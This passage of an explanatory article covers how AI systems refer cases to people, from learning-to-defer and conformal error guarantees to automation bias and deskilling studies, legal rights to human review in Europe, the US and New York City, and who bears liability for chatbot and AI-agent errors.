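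Learning-to-defer methods are meant to find such patterns. During training, developers give the model both the correct answers and the answers that people gave, and add "defer" to its list of possible outputs. The penalty for deferring depends on whether the person was right. In the method from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), developers can also give less weight to cases the expert gets right, so that training concentrates on those the expert gets wrong.

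The drawback is that someone has to collect people's answers to many training cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that research in this field generally assumes these answers are already available or can be collected without a budget limit, and proposes a way to train with fewer of them. A bank would also have to update the system when experienced clerks left, because the new staff might make different mistakes.

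### Guaranteeing an error rate

Conformal prediction can guarantee a maximum error rate even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. Suppose a bank has 999 past checks with known amounts and wants 99% reliability. For each check, it scores how poorly the true amount fits the model, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that amount. It sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as its limit. (In general, with n checks and a permitted error rate of α, the limit is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)

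For each new check, the software lists every amount whose score is within the limit. This list has at least a 99% chance of including the true amount. The bank can accept the check if the list has exactly one amount and otherwise pass it to a person.

But the 99% applies to all checks, including the referred ones. If only half of the lists contain a single amount, up to 2% of the accepted checks could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers a model gives. Its method measures that rate on calibration cases at different thresholds, adds a margin for chance, and picks the loosest threshold that still meets the target. Suppose a bank wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted checks are wrong. A threshold fixed in advance that accepts 1,000 calibration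 checks would meet that target only if at most four of them were wrong.

Such guarantees normally assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A random sample of last month's checks meets this condition if next month's checks are similar. The condition fails if forgers change their methods or a hospital installs a new scanner.

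The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all cases. If foreign licenses were 5% of an identity checker's cases, it could make errors on 15% of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%, provided its error rate on the rest was about 0.26%.

### Cases that need a person anyway

The referral rule can fail on inputs unlike the training data because a system can be confidently wrong about them. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that Chow's rule can accept every such case that an ideal system would reject. The check reader that returned the same 2024 date for 400 Indian checks shows how badly a model can perform outside its training set. A bank needs a separate test to flag unfamiliar documents, and someone to examine the ones it flags.

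Irreversible actions need a person because even a very low error rate may be too high. Suppose a wrong transfer would cost $50,000, a call to the customer costs $10, and the employee who calls still lets a bad transfer through once in every 1,000 calls. The call is then worth making if the AI's error rate is above 0.12%. The bank would need about 2,500 correct transfers in a row to be 95% confident that the AI's average error rate was below this threshold, and some kinds of transfer could still be riskier than the average. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by letting an organization set a limit on severe failures, separate from its target for overall accuracy.

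When someone contests a decision, the complaint is evidence that the system was wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, a document checker with Microblink's error rates refused 3,119 honest people and stopped 991 forgeries. If all the honest people appealed but only one forger in ten did, about 97% of the appeals would be justified. Running the same photograph through the same software would probably give the same answer, but an employee can ask for other evidence. Some disputes, such as one over an essay mark, have no agreed right answer, so an error rate can't be measured for them.

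Other people can't get a result at all, perhaps because they have no suitable phone or no document the software accepts. The system is certain to fail for them, however low its average failure rate, so q is 1 and referral makes sense whenever h is less than (1 − r)L.

During an outage, the AI system can't handle any requests, so they all go to staff. A bank whose assistant receives 50,000 requests a day and refers 2% of them to staff needs enough people to handle 1,000 a day. If the assistant stops working for one hour of a ten-hour day, staff receive about 5,000 requests, as many as they normally get in five days. The bank can postpone some of these, but it needs a plan for customers who have lost a card or have a payment due that day.

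## Does human fallback work, and who is entitled to it?

People catch many of a machine's errors, but they catch fewer when they see its answer first or when errors are rare, and perhaps when they no longer practice the task. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when they saw a wrong AI suggestion. European law gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions. American rights are patchier, and New York City's proposal to let customers reach a person in one step may not apply to the largest banks.

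### Wrong suggestions and the people who see them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

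| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, but the most experienced group had just five people. The experiment also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same mammograms without a suggestion. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighboring categories can lead to similar care.

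Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The errors misled physicians even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

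### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer who has approved 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reported that by June 2026 bank leaders were starting to worry about staff missing errors by models that are usually right.

The best evidence on whether human fallback works comes from cancer screening without AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%.

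The later session also differed in that it was plainly a test and nobody had patients waiting. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied how common disease was between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect. But they measured how well readers ranked sick patients above healthy ones, and a reader can rank patients just as well while becoming less willing to call any of them sick. Experiments with simulated baggage X-rays suggest that people who rarely find a weapon still see just as well but need stronger evidence before they report one. Telling a reviewer to pay attention may therefore do little good.

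### Does using AI make people worse at the job?

People who take over from a machine must be able to do its work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, looked for signs that this ability fades among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four Polish centers had started using AI in some examinations to mark suspected growths on the screen. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

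This study was observational, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The patients may have changed, and the centers did many more examinations after AI was introduced, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. A loss of skill wouldn't easily explain that, unless the software was of little help. The study covered 19 very experienced doctors over a short period, and can't show whether the effect lasts or grows.

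*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how people acquire a skill. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. Compared with students who had no chatbot, grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version. On an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without one, while the hint version did no significant harm. A trainee clerk who only approves the machine's readings may similarly do worse when the machine is unavailable. Experienced staff might not, since they learned the task before the machine was introduced.

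### When a better machine has worse reviewers

If a system makes E errors and reviewers catch a share c of them, then

errors that get through = E × (1 − c).

Suppose a bank has staff review all 10,000 of its system's decisions. The vendor then cuts the error rate tenfold, but the reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 30% of them instead of 80%. (These rates are hypothetical.)

| | Old system | New system |
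|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 10 |
| Caught by reviewers | 80 | 3 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 7 |
| Review time per error caught, at one minute per case | 2 hours | 56 hours |

The number of errors that get through falls only about threefold. Customers are still better off, and would be even if the reviewers caught nothing. But the reviewers have become a poor safeguard and may do harm. If they wrongly change one correct decision in 1,000, they add about ten errors but catch only three. The bank would do better to have them review only the doubtful cases, where errors are more common, provided the system can identify those cases.

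### What helps reviewers

People can add a lot when their judgment is independent of the machine's. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) asked 57 forensic face examiners to decide whether 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. On a measure of telling matches from non-matches, where 1.0 is perfect, the typical examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's rating with the algorithm's, the typical score was 1.0, better than two examiners achieved together. The test was small. The examiners also had months to complete it, and untrained students scored only 0.68, so a bank shouldn't expect the same gain from a clerk with 30 seconds per selfie.

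One way to preserve this independence is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they also asked for a colleague's opinion less often. Answering first can therefore make people stubborn as well as independent. It also takes more time, so it probably makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

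Planting known errors among the cases makes errors less rare for reviewers. In the baggage experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback kept people alert to weapons during later stretches when they were rare. If a bank added 200 known errors to the new system's 10,000 decisions, reviewers would see an error about once in 49 cases instead of once in 1,000, for 2% more work. The bank could also use the planted errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch, to within about six percentage points if that share were 80%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers who learn to spot obvious fakes may still miss a plausible wrong amount.

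Human fallback works only if customers can reach a reviewer. Suppose a bank has ten employees who each need an average of six minutes per call, so together they can handle 100 calls an hour. Under the standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, the average wait is about 1.2 minutes at 80 calls an hour and 10 minutes at 95. Above 100, the queue keeps growing. A team with enough staff for an ordinary day can therefore fail after a small rise in referrals, let alone an outage of the AI system. The bank needs extra staff on call or a way to answer urgent calls first.

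### Rights in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

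Among these services, a refused loan is the clearest example of an automated decision, and a refused bank account may also qualify. A chatbot's misstatement of an account balance probably doesn't, because it isn't a decision about the customer. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company can't avoid the rules by having an employee routinely approve the output, because European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. They have no simple test for whether the reviewer ever does.

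Article 22 has applied since 2018. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even when a person could have made it. A separate directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, comes closer to a right to deal with a person instead of a chatbot. Customers using an online tool can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

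The EU AI Act instead regulates the system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make a good review more likely, but they don't give applicants a general right to request one.

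| Service | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a passport | Generally not, if it only confirms a claimed identity |
| Reading checks | Generally not |
| Bank assistant | Not for balance inquiries, but yes if it assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| Scoring exams or watching for cheating | Yes, in education and vocational training |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
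| Diagnostic software | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

A general assistant's legal status depends on what its provider intends it for, so OpenAI's statement that its health product isn't meant for diagnosis matters, even though many people ask it whether to see a doctor.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the Act lists directly, such as exam scoring, credit assessment and emergency triage. They are due to apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

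### Rights in the United States

No general American law gives people a right to deal with a human instead of an automated system. NIST SP 800-63-4, the federal identity guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues that became final in the summer of 2025, comes close for identity checks. It requires a complaints process that people can easily find, with staff who can override the result if software handles the complaint. It also provides for trusted referees, who are employees trained to judge cases where an applicant can't meet the normal requirements, perhaps because she has no current ID. A relative or someone else who knows the applicant can vouch for her. The guidelines bind federal agencies, but a private bank has to follow them only if it has adopted them or agreed to do so.

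Colorado's law covers more decisions but gives weaker protection in each. From January 1, 2027, people can ask for meaningful human review of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The company must provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", considering the potential harm, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. If it refuses on those grounds, it must support the refusal with specific evidence. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues, so the right may be hard to enforce when it takes effect.

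### New York City's one-step rule

On October 20, 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules against chatbots and phone menus that keep customers from reaching a person. A business would have to tell customers at the start that the system is automated. It would also have to let them reach a person in a single step, such as a button or voice command, and Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that customers wouldn't have to give a reason. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as a phone number, an email address or a callback. The city would presume that a business offering neither a person nor an alternative was breaking the law, though the business could try to prove otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated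 Customer Service Systems*.

The rule's alternatives to a live employee are modest but could matter a good deal. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a public comment from a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system just to leave a message. The customer was asking for a voicemail inbox, which the rule would allow.

New York City's proposed rule on customer service chatbots would fine companies $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that, including companies outside the city that do business there, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). A large bank might find such fines cheaper than hiring staff, unless the city counted every conversation as a violation. Lawsuits could cost more, because a separate bill before the city council would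 let customers sue, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the chatbot rule could support such claims, according to National Law Review.

Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. The one-step transfer doesn't require that judgment, because the customer decides when to leave the chatbot. His question is harder to answer for the part of the proposal that forbids businesses from advertising customer service and then repeatedly giving irrelevant or wrong answers. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that reaching a person will help if that person is tied to a script or has no authority to fix the problem. His concern seems to fit the earlier example of a customer who was passed between three agents while her dispute stayed unopened.

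Bank customers may gain nothing from the rule. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. National Law Review says it is unclear whether the rule would cover national banks or state-chartered ones. Chase, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo are national banks, so an exemption would leave out many of the assistants that most customers use.

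The rule is not in force. The city first scheduled the public hearing for November 19, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), published on October 30, lists December 18 as both the hearing date and the comment deadline. On November 26, the law firm WilmerHale still listed the rule as a proposal in *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). A bill on the New York State Senate's website would go further by requiring larger companies to connect callers to a person within five minutes.

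### Who pays for the error?

A company may have to pay compensation when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow such refunds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another.

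The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, which many customers wouldn't have. Under New York City's proposed rules, a business similarly couldn't avoid liability by blaming its technology.

American banks take the opposite position on AI agents that customers bring themselves. Such an agent, made by another company, might log in to a customer's account to pay bills or move savings to a better rate. Infobae's *JPMorgan, Bank of America y Citibank advierten que los clientes serán responsables* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 Business Insider report on emails in which banks warned customers about these tools. Ally told customers that they are responsible for what an AI service does on their behalf, including when it misunderstands them. Chase warned that authorized transactions may be irreversible.

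The contracts vary:

- JPMorgan Chase's agreement, in force since October 27, prohibits outside tools from using a customer's login details, according to More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors, "There's a liability transfer."
- Citi holds customers responsible for what third-party agents do, even if an agent is hacked. This doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.
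- Wells Fargo, since November 24, treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its authority. The customer has to withdraw the agent's permission, keep proof of having done so and show it if asked. American Banker reported these terms first, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*.

The banks have a reasonable argument. They didn't choose the agent and can't test it, and a customer can withdraw the agent's permission without the bank knowing. But the customer can't test it either. Suppose an agent makes 240 payments a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. It then has a 70% chance of making at least one mistake in the first year. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.5%, the customer would need about 600 correct payments in a row, which would take two and a half years.

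A contract also can't remove rights that federal law gives customers. Under the rules on electronic transfers, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorized transfer normally loses no more than $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if it was made by a person the customer gave access to, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had her permission. Wells Fargo's terms resemble this exception. The law is unsettled on whether software counts as such a "person", and on what happens if it carries on after the customer tells it to stop. Citi's term on hacked agents looks easier to challenge, because a thief who steals login details from an agent is not someone the customer gave access to.

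On December 3, 2026, New York State's banking regulator opened an inquiry into how companies use AI agents in consumer finance and what controls they have, and signaled that it may seek new safeguards (Hill, 2026, *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*).
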